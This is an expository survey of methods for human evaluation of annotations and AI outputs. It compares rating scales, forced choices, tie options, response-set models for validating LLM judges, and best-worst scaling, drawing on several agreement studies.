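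Ranking sources by their average rating also assumes that evaluators rank gambles by expected value, since otherwise the ranking may not match their preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person ranks gambles this way when their preferences meet four conditions. One condition, independence, requires that someone who prefers source X to source Y still prefers X when the same amount of a third kind of output is mixed into both. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think offensive output breaks this condition. If a small amount of it makes both systems unusable, the evaluator no longer cares which is better, although the averages still differ. A helpline that sorts messages by emotion might likewise find an annotator unusable if they occasionally label a suicidal message "amusement", whatever their average rating.

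Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also compared average ratings with an alternative method, using stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They expected evaluators to prefer each size to the next one down, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to be indifferent between human stories and the largest model's. Average ratings on a five-point scale matched two of these five expectations. All five held when evaluators instead read samples from two sources and estimated how often they would prefer one source to the other. Evaluators also rated the largest model's stories significantly higher than human ones, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider likely to be wrong. That result is wrong only if their expectation was right, though, and researchers testing whether AI work is better than human work can't choose a method by assuming the answer.

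### A choice as a contest between two impressions

Unlike ratings, forced choices don't require people to agree on what a 6 means. Licht and colleagues cite several studies in which pairwise comparisons ranked texts more robustly than direct ratings did, and one study that suggests the opposite. But forced choices also rest on assumptions, which are explicit in the standard models.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the older of the two main models in 1927. It assumes that each label has a hidden quality, q_G for GPT-4's label and q_H for the human label. Here, that means perceived quality, not correctness. An evaluator's impression of each label is its quality plus some random error, and the evaluator chooses the label with the larger impression.

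GPT-4's label therefore wins whenever the errors don't cancel its lead, q_G − q_H. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ√2. This gives

P(GPT-4's label wins) = Φ((q_G − q_H) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the two qualities are equal, the result is Φ(0), or 50%. A share of 62% means that the expression in brackets is about 0.31, so GPT-4's label is ahead by 0.43σ.

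The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 is the same contest with a slightly different curve for the errors, a lopsided bell called the Gumbel distribution. The difference between two Gumbel errors follows a logistic curve, and the formula becomes simpler:

P(GPT-4's label wins) = e^(q_G) / (e^(q_G) + e^(q_H))

The odds of winning are e raised to the gap in quality. A 62% share of wins gives odds of 62 to 38, or 1.63, which means a gap of 0.49. The Elo rating system used in chess follows the same curve, and *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) gives its formula. On the Elo scale, a 62% share is a lead of about 85 points.

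Researchers can check the predictions of both models. If label A beats B 62% of the time and B beats C equally often, the odds multiply, so A should beat C about 73% of the time. Errors also tend to average out when each item meets many opponents. Haak and Schaer simulated 1,000 texts with hidden scores from 1 to 1,000 and a judge who picked the right text about 80% of the time when the scores were 90 apart. After 24 rounds, or 12,000 comparisons, the recovered ranking correlated at 0.92 with the true one. In the Michigan study each label met only one opponent, so errors averaged out far less for any single label.

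The formulas depend only on the difference in quality between the two labels, so a preference share can't show whether both are good or both are bad.

The share also doesn't measure how much better one label is, because it depends on the gap between the labels relative to the evaluators' errors. If σ is halved and the labels stay the same, the share in Thurstone's model rises from 62% to 73%. Evaluators who made no errors would choose the better label every time, even if it were only slightly better. A higher share may therefore mean better labels or more careful evaluators.

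Pooling choices on many texts into one share can also hide how badly the usual winner does on the texts it loses. Suppose GPT-4's label gets a 5 and the human label a 4 on 62 comments, while on 38 others GPT-4's label gets a 1 and the human label a 7. GPT-4 wins 62% of the choices, but its mean rating is 3.5 against 5.1 for the human labels. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make the same objection to choice shares: people may not want a system that usually wins if it sometimes fails catastrophically. The Michigan ratings rule out this pattern, since GPT-4's labels got fewer low ratings than the human ones did.

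### From ratings to a predicted share

The simplest way to connect ratings to forced choices is to assume that evaluators choose the label they rated higher and pick at random when the ratings are equal. Predicting the share of choices each label receives then requires knowing how often each was rated higher. The Michigan tables list the ratings for each source separately, not in pairs, so the prediction also requires an assumption about how the ratings pair up.

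Suppose first that the two ratings are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Write g₁ to g₇ for the shares of GPT-4's labels at each rating and h₁ to h₇ for the human labels. GPT-4's label gets a 7 in 29.8% of evaluations, and 80.8% of human labels get less than 7, so this combination accounts for 0.298 × 0.808 = 24.1% of pairs. Doing the same for every rating gives

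P(GPT-4's label ahead) = Σ gₖ(h₁ + … + hₖ₋₁) = 51.1%

P(equal ratings) = Σ gₖhₖ = 17.6%

and the human label is ahead in the remaining 31.4%. Splitting the ties evenly predicts a share of 51.1 + 8.8 = 59.9%, or about 60%. The observed share was 62%. If ties broke in the same proportion as the other pairs, the prediction would be 62% as well. So a gap of 0.6 points and a share of 62% are roughly what one would expect to see together, and there is no need for evaluators to have used some extra standard when choosing.

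Independence is a convenience, however, and almost certainly false. Generous evaluators give both labels high ratings, and two overlapping sets of labels will fit about equally well, so both of these push the ratings to move together. The labels are also rivals. Someone who is sure the writer is angry will rate "anger" high and "joy" low, which pushes the ratings apart. The effect on the prediction can be large:

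| How the ratings pair up | GPT-4's label ahead | Equal | Human label ahead | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High with high, as far as possible | 60% | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Independent | 51% | 18% | 31% | 60% |
| High with low, as far as possible | 56% | 5% | 39% | 58% |

In the first row, the human label is never rated higher than GPT-4's, because GPT-4's ratings are higher at every level and the only other source of variation is the evaluator's generosity. Real evaluators will be nowhere near this extreme, but even a modest tendency for the two ratings to rise and fall together would raise the prediction from 60% to 62%. The good fit is therefore not evidence that the ratings were independent. If evaluators wanted their choices to be consistent with their ratings, that would also have improved the fit.

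Equal ratings also don't always mean indifference. On a whole-number scale, someone whose exact opinions are 5.2 and 5.9 may give both labels a 6 and still prefer one. If the two ratings were independent, more than six in ten ties would be at 6 or 7, where the evaluator likes both labels. A different model covers what people do when they like both.

### When both labels are reasonable

In Thurstone's model, one label always makes the stronger impression. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) instead consider a rater who thinks more than one answer is reasonable but has to give just one. Their model separates what the rater believes from the answer recorded on the form.

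The response set is the set of all the options a rater considers reasonable. With two labels it can be GPT-4's label only, the human label only, or both. (It could also be neither, which is left out here for simplicity.) The model has four parts:

- θ lists the share of raters who hold each response set when they work carefully.
- E, the error matrix, contains the probability that a rater who would carefully give one response set gives another, say because they overlooked an option.
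- F, the forced-choice matrix, contains the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each option when they may pick only one.
- O lists the resulting share of forced choices for each option.

Together they give O = F(Eθ). Errors (E) first turn careful response sets into the ones people would report, and the forced choice (F) then reduces each of those sets to a single answer.

For a choice between two labels, F looks like this:

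| | Accepts only GPT-4's label | Accepts only the human label | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks GPT-4's label | 1 | 0 | f |
| Picks the human label | 0 | 1 | 1 − f |

If nobody makes errors, raters in the first two columns always pick the one label they accept. Choices in the third column depend on f, the chance that a rater who accepts both labels picks GPT-4's. GPT-4's preference share is then the share of raters who accept only its label, plus f times the share who accept both.

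A forced choice can give the same result for groups with different opinions of the labels. Suppose 100 people each choose between GPT-4's label and a human one. If 62 accept only GPT-4's label and 38 accept only the human one, 62% choose GPT-4's. If 24 accept only GPT-4's label and the other 76 accept both and guess, half of the guessers pick GPT-4's, so 24 + 38 = 62% choose it again. But 38 people in the first group think the human label is reasonable, compared with 76 in the second.

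These are two of infinitely many possibilities. All 100 people might accept both labels and each pick GPT-4's 62% of the time, perhaps because it is more specific. Collecting more votes would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which possibility is true. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that when there are more possible response sets than options on the form, forced choices alone can't identify raters' response sets.

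Errors can also change GPT-4's share. Suppose one in five of the people in the second group who accept both labels overlooks the human one. Firm votes for GPT-4 rise from 24 to about 39 and the number of guessers falls to about 61, so GPT-4's share rises from 62% to 70% even though nobody's considered opinion has changed. If the same number of people overlooked each label, the errors would cancel and the share would stay at 62%.

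Agreement between evaluators can't distinguish the two groups either. Two people drawn at random from either group would choose the same label 53% of the time. Asking the same person twice might distinguish them, because firm believers should repeat their choice and guessers should switch half the time. But Spiller's experiment showed that people tend to repeat pure guesses too, so a consistent answer isn't proof of a firm opinion.

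The accuracy ratings are more helpful. Suppose an evaluator accepts a label if they rate it 5 or higher, which is above the midpoint. In the Michigan study, 72.5% of evaluations then accepted GPT-4's label and 59.0% accepted the human one. These add up to 131.5%, so at least 31.5% of evaluations must have accepted both, and up to 59% may have. With a cutoff of 4, the minimum that accepted both is about 61%. The first group, in which nobody accepts both labels, is therefore a poor description of the Michigan evaluators.

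The model uses the same f for every rater of a given item, but some people may always favour the more specific label and others the shorter one. It also treats acceptance as all or nothing, so someone who barely tolerates a label counts the same as someone who finds it perfect.

### Experiments on choosing AI judges

Guerdan and colleagues developed the model for the practical problem of choosing a language model to rate the output of other AI systems for qualities such as toxicity or factual accuracy. Companies increasingly use language models as judges in this way. To pick one, they typically compare several models' ratings with people's forced choices and take the model that agrees most often.

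Forced choice can make a model and a person appear to disagree when they hold the same opinion. Both may think that a summary could reasonably count as fluent or as not fluent. If the person picks "not fluent" and the model picks "fluent", the comparison records a disagreement. Another model may match the person's forced answers even though the two would accept quite different options.

The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed 31% worse than judges selected with response sets.

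According to the earlier version, the researchers asked each model the same questions in both formats, ten times per item, to measure how its forced choices related to its response sets. They then scored the judges on deciding which outputs to block and on estimating how common a property is. An output counted as having the property if more than a certain share of raters included that answer in their response sets.

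The models differed widely in how they resolved doubtful cases. When they judged whether summaries were fluent, the probability that a model that had answered "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. On that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked as the best judge by one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 28 percentage points of error.

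The datasets in these experiments contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume a probability that a person who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. They repeated the analysis for a range of probabilities. The best forced-choice measure compares the spread of people's votes with the spread of the model's answers, instead of comparing majorities. It did nearly as well as response sets when the assumed probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3. The case against forced choice is therefore strong only for items that many people find ambiguous, and the experiments don't establish how common such items are in practice.

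### Ties, multiple answers and degrees of preference

The most direct remedy is to let evaluators say that the labels are equal. Another is to ask them to select every label that is reasonable. For the two groups of 100 people, the formats would give these results if everyone who accepted both labels said so:

| Question format | 62 accept only GPT-4's label, 38 only the human one | 24 accept only GPT-4's label, 76 accept both |
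|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | GPT-4 62, human 38 | GPT-4 62, human 38 |
| Choice with a tie option | GPT-4 62, human 38, tie 0 | GPT-4 24, human 0, tie 76 |
| Select all that apply | GPT-4 62, human 38 | GPT-4 100, human 76 |

A tie option works well only if "tie" has one meaning. Evaluators might choose it when both labels are good, when both are bad, or when they can't interpret the text. Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend defining the tie option unambiguously. "Both labels are reasonable" and "neither label is reasonable" would need to be separate answers.

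People also differ in how close two labels must be before they call a tie, and Thurstone's model can include this. Suppose an evaluator declares a tie whenever the two impressions differ by less than some threshold t. Writing d for the gap in quality and s for the standard deviation of the difference between the errors, the probabilities are

P(GPT-4's label wins) = Φ((d − t) / s)

P(human label wins) = Φ((−d − t) / s)

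and a tie takes whatever remains. With no threshold and the same gap as before, GPT-4's label wins 62% of the time. With a threshold of a quarter of s, the result is 52% for GPT-4's label, 29% for the human label and 19% ties. Doubling the threshold gives 42%, 21% and 37%. The labels are the same in all three cases, so the number of ties partly measures how decisive the evaluators are.

How researchers treat ties can change the main result. If they drop ties, GPT-4's share of the remaining choices rises from 62% to 64% with the smaller threshold and to 67% with the larger one. If they count each tie as half a win for each side, the share stays between 60% and 62%. Comparing shares from studies with different tie rules therefore requires converting them to the same rule first.

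The threshold model also provides the best argument for forced choice. It assumes that an evaluator who would have called a tie usually still has a faint impression that one label is better. Forcing a choice records that impression, and over thousands of choices these impressions add up. In the response-set model, the evaluator may have no such impression and may choose by habit or by the label's position on the screen. The right model probably varies from text to text. The Michigan researchers put the labels in random order, which stops a habit of picking the first option from favouring either source, but doesn't stop a habit of picking the longer label from doing so.

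"Select all that apply" avoids the threshold and shows whether each label is acceptable, including when neither is. But it doesn't show which label the 76 people who accept both prefer. Luke Guerdan, who posted the study's code on GitHub, expects that it could save people time on simple questions, because they no longer have to agonise over a single answer, but could slow them down when there are many options. He says more research is needed.

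A graded preference, with answers such as "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same", records some information about how much better one label seems, which a forced choice does not. It would distinguish someone who finds the human label absurd from someone who finds it nearly as good. But as with ratings, people can use the scale differently and the steps between answers can be unequal. An answer of "about the same" also doesn't show whether both labels are good or both are bad. The Michigan evaluators' pairs of ratings already contain most of the information a graded preference would add, since a 6 and a 5 suggest a slight preference and a 7 and a 2 suggest a strong one.

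Researchers who already have a large set of forced choices can still use them. Guerdan and colleagues suggest estimating F by asking raters both the forced-choice question and the "select all that apply" question about a small sample of items. In their experiments, about 100 paired answers worked almost as well as knowing F exactly. Emotion labels would need a separate sample for each dataset, because people who accept both "anger" and "annoyance" for a Reddit comment may not choose between them the way they would choose between "sadness" and "anger" for a personal story.

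## Experiments that collected ratings and choices on the same items

In the Michigan study, evaluators chose between two labels moments after rating them, so their choices may partly repeat their ratings. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had evaluators do the two tasks at different times. After an hour of training, 33 computer science graduate students judged 720 conversations, each with two possible replies from an AI system. In one task, the students scored each reply from 1 to 5 for quality. In the other, they saw both replies, picked the better one or neither, and marked whether it was a little or much better. Each student did both tasks on the same 40 conversations, in a different order each time, and two students judged each conversation.

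To compare the formats, the researchers turned each pair of scores into a preference, with equal scores counting as no preference. Two students agreed on 54% of conversations when their preferences came from ratings and on 59% when they chose directly. Kappa was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for choices. The students therefore agreed about equally well either way, although developers who train AI models on human feedback usually collect choices because they expect them to be more reliable.

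A student's two answers matched for 60% of conversations and showed opposite preferences for 12%. For the remaining 28%, the student had a preference in only one of the two tasks.

The students' 60% match rate probably reflects some ordinary inconsistency as well as any effect of the format, because people also contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice. The students answered each question only once, so the experiment didn't measure how consistent they were. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, crowd workers rated 180 words and phrases twice on a nine-point scale, from a few minutes to a few days apart. They changed 37% of their ratings, by an average of 1.27 points.

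Dsouza and Kovatchev also looked at which items divided people. They called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart, either on the 1–5 rating scale or on the choice scale, which ran from −2 ("first reply much better") to +2 ("second reply much better"). About 10% of the ratings and 13% of the choices were ambiguous, but mostly for different conversations. The two sets of ambiguous items had an overlap score of 0.25, on a measure where identical sets would score 1 and unrelated sets a little over 0.1. The researchers conclude that whether an item is hard to judge depends more on the question than on the item.

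That conclusion may be too strong. Suppose a strict student gives the two replies a 1 and a 2, and a generous student gives them a 4 and a 5. Their ratings differ by three points on each reply, but they prefer the same one, so this conversation would be ambiguous only in the rating task. With just two judges per item, repeating the same task might also have produced a rather different list. Still, researchers who want to find the comments that divide evaluators shouldn't assume that ratings and forced choices will identify the same ones.

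### When ratings and choices conflict

An earlier experiment found much more conflict. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected judgements of 500 pairs of AI replies from crowd workers. Some workers rated each reply from 1 to 7, while others saw the pairs and chose the better reply or "equal". The researchers combined the answers of three workers per item in each format. The results for each pair compare as follows:

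| | Chose first reply | Chose second reply | Chose "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated first reply higher | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Rated second reply higher | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Rated them equal | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs (13.1 + 14.2 + 13.3). GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats and was consistent on 42% of them. In a small test, GPT-4 was consistent on 50%.

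Most conflicts between the human ratings and choices involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, while in only 14.2% the two formats produced different winners. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same reply about two-thirds of the time. But overall agreement was weak, with a kappa of only about 0.11, because chance alone would produce 33% consistency given how often each answer occurred. Counting a tie as a partial match raises kappa to around 0.2, still well below the 0.50 that Dsouza and Kovatchev found for students judging the same replies twice.

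This difference may be mainly because Bansal and colleagues used separate groups of 13 workers for ratings and choices. Their conflicts therefore include ordinary differences of opinion between people. In one example, the choosers liked a reply for being dense, and the raters marked it down for it. The format may have caused this, or the two groups may have had different tastes.

Another of their tests suggests that the switch from numbers to choices doesn't fully explain the disagreement. They also collected ratings with both replies scored at the same time, and compared these with the ratings of single replies. The two sets of ratings implied different preferences for 58% of pairs, about as often as ratings and choices did. The Michigan evaluators scored both labels for a text before choosing, so their ratings may already have been partly comparative.

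The format can also affect which system appears to win. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies from the same chatbot. People compared the picks with replies from a fixed rival model. Without any picking, the chatbot won 33.9% of these contests when people judged by choosing. Picking improved its win rate by these amounts, in percentage points:

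| | People judged by choosing | People judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Picks guided by choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Picks guided by ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

People who chose between replies would conclude that training on choices works about twice as well, while people who rated replies would see no real difference. With only 553 test instructions, the 0.7-point gap in the second column is indistinguishable from chance, and the 5.9-point gap in the first is only about twice its standard error. The pattern is plausible but needs a larger test. If it holds for labels, one version of a model could have a clearly higher preference share than another but the same ratings.

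### Seeing two items together

Evaluators who choose between two items give a different kind of answer from those who rate items one at a time, and they also see both items at once. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested these two differences separately. Professional translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or picked the better of two shown side by side without marking errors. In the last format, they could also call the two about the same. The same three translators judged each item in all three formats.

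For English-to-German translations, agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.23 when they marked errors one translation at a time, 0.24 when they simply chose between two translations, and 0.36 when they marked errors in two translations side by side. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.22, 0.24 and 0.25. Choosing therefore barely improved agreement over marking errors one translation at a time, while marking errors side by side improved it more, at least for German.

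The translators also marked errors that appeared in both translations more consistently when they saw the translations side by side. When they saw them one at a time, they marked the same stretch of text in both translations in 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw them side by side, they did so in about 68% and 79% of cases. Similarly, if the emotion labels "annoyance" and "anger, disappointment" both miss the sarcasm in a comment, an evaluator who sees them together might be more likely to penalise both.

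Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, also found little difference between the two methods for translation. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs and could answer "no preference". Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. Adjusting for how strict each rater was raised the figure for ratings to 0.28, and no similar adjustment exists for choices. Students who made choices were slightly more self-consistent than those who gave ratings (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

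Two small studies from 2026 had opposite results. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had eight people answer ten questions in each of three tasks. They rated how well a caption described an image, chose which of two images had the better-matching caption, and chose the better of two captions for one image. The last task is the most similar to choosing between two labels for one comment. Agreement between participants (average kappa) was 0.69 for preferences derived from ratings, 0.85 for choices between images and 0.78 for choices between captions.

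These figures are fragile. The 0.85 depends on one participant, who disagreed with the others on two of the ten questions, while the other seven agreed completely. The items also differed between tasks, and many of the choices were easy. In the dataset the captions came from, the two options in the second task differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale. In the third task the gap was 1.16 points, and agreement was lower. Choosing saved less than a second per question because participants had to read two captions.

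*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) describes a similar survey about paintings, with five usable participants. Here choosing was much faster than rating, at 11 seconds per item compared with 27, but people agreed less when choosing. For abstract paintings, correlations between participants were 0.46 to 0.49 for ratings and 0.24 to 0.28 for choices. All the participants rated first, so some may have been tired or bored by the time they chose. Both studies are too small to settle the question.

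### Ratings as anchors for a ranking

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of choices. The researchers recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five for each of three types of painting, and gave each group 50 paintings. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and colour. After a two-day break, the experts compared 612 pairs drawn from the same paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

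The researchers ranked the paintings separately for each expert and measured how similar the rankings were with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. But each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons and received only one rating per quality, so errors averaged out more in the rankings based on choices. A fairer test converts the ratings into preferences on the same 612 pairs and compares single judgements. On that test, kappa was 0.373 for choices and 0.306 for ratings, so agreement was still higher for choices, but by a smaller margin.

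A likely reason is that the experts used the scale differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, even though everyone had seen reference paintings for each score and could look at them again at any time. The share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Personal habits also affected the choices. One expert never called a tie, and another called one for about a quarter of pairs.

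Two features of the design may have favoured choices over ratings. The experts always rated first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Every expert also chose the painting labelled A in more than half of the pairs, and one did so in 70%. If the same painting was labelled A for all five experts, a shared habit of picking A would have made their rankings more alike.

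Choices also took much more expert time than ratings, about 108 hours in total (roughly seven hours per expert) compared with about 7 hours (roughly half an hour per expert). A ranking from one expert's choices correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' choices. A ranking from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings, and those three experts needed less than an hour and a half between them. If time is limited, adding more raters may therefore be more useful than collecting more choices.

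Zhao and colleagues recommend combining the formats, because choices order the paintings well but can't show whether the top one is excellent or merely better than the rest. Their method has three steps:

1. Find a few paintings on whose ratings the experts nearly agreed, up to two each with scores of around 2, 3 and 4. These are the anchors.
2. Calculate Elo scores from the choices, going through all the pairs many times. After each pass, move the anchors' scores part of the way back towards the values implied by their ratings.
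3. Convert every painting's Elo score, q, to the five-point scale with an S-shaped curve, ŝ = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b)), choosing a and b so that the anchors end up near their ratings.

The researchers repeated the calculation with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without anchors. The results therefore don't depend much on the choice of model, but the agreement isn't independent evidence that the scores are right, because both calculations use the same choices and anchors.

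This method wouldn't work on the Michigan data, where each label was compared with only one other. Simply merging the two kinds of answer may not help much either. When Dsouza and Kovatchev treated ratings and choices as four judgements of each conversation, alpha was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for choices alone.

### Choosing the best and worst of four

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each comparison. Evaluators see several items, usually four, and pick the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. If someone picks A as the most positive of four words and D as the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, and both B and C rank above D. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

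Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale by asking crowdworkers how positive or negative 3,207 words and phrases were. They collected about 64,000 answers in each format, split each set randomly in half, scored every term from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. This correlation, called split-half reliability, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many answers to reach 0.95.

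The gap was much wider for difficult phrases. For those containing a negation, reliability was 0.91 with best-worst scaling and 0.78 with ratings. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. Such phrases probably have similar scores, which makes them hard to put in order with either method. But people seem to find it harder to decide whether "nothing wrong" deserves a 1 or a 2 than to decide that it is less positive than "very good".

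In their comparison, Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted one judgement of four terms as equal to one rating, although the evaluator has to read four times as much and give two answers. They didn't compare the effort involved, so best-worst scaling may save less money than the 30% figure suggests. The method also doesn't guarantee reliable results. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) used it to measure how closely sentences were related in meaning in African and Asian languages, and reports split-half reliabilities from 0.64 to 0.96, depending on the dataset.

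*You are an expert annotator* (2024) also applies best-worst scaling to the automatic labelling of emotion intensity. The method would suit a comparison of labels from, say, two people and two models. With only one human label and one model label, picking the best also determines the worst, so the question becomes an ordinary forced choice.

### Why the results differ

| Judges and items | Ratings | Choices | Measure |
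|---|---|---|---|
| 33 students, AI replies | 0.38 | 0.40 | Kappa |
| 15 art specialists, paintings | 0.31 | 0.37 | Kappa |
| 8 participants, captions for one image | 0.69 | 0.78 | Kappa |
| 5 participants, abstract paintings | 0.46–0.49 | 0.24–0.28 | Correlation |
| 30 students, translations | 0.23 | 0.24 | Alpha |
| Translators, English to German | 0.23 (marking errors) | 0.24 | Alpha |
| Crowd workers, words and phrases | 0.95 | 0.98 (best-worst) | Split-half reliability |

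Choices do better than ratings in six of the seven rows, but often by a trivial amount. The rows can't be compared with each other directly. Split-half reliability, for example, concerns averages over many people, which can be very stable even when individuals often disagree, while the other rows concern agreement between individuals.

The choice of items strongly affects agreement. Song and colleagues deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality, and agreement was low in every format. Minni and colleagues found high agreement, but many of their pairs had an obvious winner. Easy pairs can make forced choice look reliable even if it barely improves reliability on close pairs. The Michigan pairs, which exclude identical labels, were probably closer to the difficult end of this range.

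How ties are counted can reverse the result within a single study. If only identical answers count as agreement, Dsouza and Kovatchev's students agreed more often when choosing than when rating (59% against 54%). If "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer, they agreed more often when rating (86% against 81%). Choosing led to more matching preferences and more direct contradictions. A forced choice with no tie option, like the one in the Michigan study, would turn some of the students' "no preference" answers into matches and others into contradictions.

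Removing unreliable data can have a similar effect. Kreutzer and colleagues found almost no difference between the formats at first. After they adjusted for strictness and dropped the people who were least consistent with themselves, alpha was 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for choices. When they instead dropped the most disputed translations, alpha was 0.32 for ratings and 0.35 for choices. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), which later summarized this work, gives the 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that ratings are more reliable, but those figures come from only 8 of the 16 raters and 5 of the 14 choosers.

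Training should help ratings more than choices, because people have to learn what each score means. That may be why Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did about as well with ratings as with choices. But the painting specialists had reference examples for every score and still agreed more when choosing than when rating, so training can't be the whole explanation.

Crowd workers usually evaluate labels, but the evidence on them is older and more limited. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 used students, professionals or only a few participants. Bansal and colleagues used crowd workers, but with a different group for each format. A crowdsourced study would separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency if the same people rated and chose on separate days and repeated each task.

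### Agreement is not accuracy

Even if choices produce higher agreement, they aren't necessarily a better measure, since a shared habit such as picking the longer label would also raise agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev found agreement without accuracy when they tested several small language models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. They counted the reply that was more predictable to a model as the one it preferred. Most pairs of models had a kappa above 0.8, about twice the figure for students, yet the models' preferences matched the students' less well than the students' matched each other's. The models agreed because they make similar predictions about what text is likely, which is different from what makes a reply good.

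A test of accuracy needs a standard other than the evaluators' agreement. Zhao and colleagues had an imperfect one, as their experts had discussed the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low quality. When the researchers took one painting from each level, the ranking from choices matched the experts' order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for the ranking from ratings. This favours choices, but the standard also came from experts' opinions.

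Emotion labels are a better standard when the writers have reported their own feelings, as in ISEAR. Researchers could check whether evaluators identify the writer's label more often by rating or by choosing. The Michigan evaluators did both for ISEAR texts, but the comparison would require their individual answers, which aren't in the published tables.

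## What evaluators' confidence says about ambiguity

When two evaluators choose different labels for the comment about the cancelled show, the comment may be ambiguous, or one of them may have misread it. Asking evaluators how confident they are may not show which is true, because researchers use "confidence" for at least three different questions, and ambiguity is only one of the things that can lower the confidence that evaluators report.

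### Three meanings of confidence

Item confidence, which the Michigan study measured, is whether an evaluator feels able to interpret the text. Answer confidence is how sure they are that the label, rating or choice they gave is right. An evaluator may have high item confidence and low answer confidence if they have no doubt that the writer of the cancelled-show comment is cross but are unsure whether to call it annoyance or anger. The reverse can happen if the two labels are "anger" and "joy", because even someone who found the comment hard to interpret would be sure of their choice.

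Session confidence is how sure someone felt across a batch of texts. The Michigan researchers asked about it in their follow-up and found that people with the longer list of emotions felt more confident but agreed less. A single rating for fifty texts can't show which ones were hard.

### Reasons for answering "no"

*Data Annotation as Measurement* draws on 132 publications and ten interviews to separate the sources of annotation problems. It reserves the word "ambiguity" for instructions that don't settle the answer, and uses "impossibility" for items that don't contain enough information. Here is how its main categories might apply to the cancelled show:

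| Source of the problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions ("ambiguity") | Should evaluators describe what the words express or what the writer felt? | Rewrite the instructions |
| Too little information ("impossibility") | The writer could be a disappointed fan or an unpaid stagehand | Show more of the conversation, or leave the comment out |
| Subjectivity | People draw the line between annoyance and anger in different places | Define the labels more closely |
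| Error | The evaluator is tired and misses the words "third time" | Give feedback or more training |

Someone who notices that the instructions are unclear or that context is missing will probably answer "no" to a confidence question. Subjectivity doesn't necessarily make people less confident. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish texts with missing information from "polyphonic" texts, which have several valid interpretations. Their example of the latter is "I hate boomers". Everyone understands it, but people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech, and each side may be completely sure. People who make a mistake without noticing will also say they are confident.

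A "no" to a confidence question can also reflect the evaluator, who may know little about the subject or be cautious about everything. In *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026), some annotators marked passages as needing more context far more often than others did. The researchers think this partly reflects each annotator's confidence, style and thoroughness. Some annotators who had chosen the same answer also mentioned alternatives in their comments, so agreement doesn't guarantee that a passage has only one reading.

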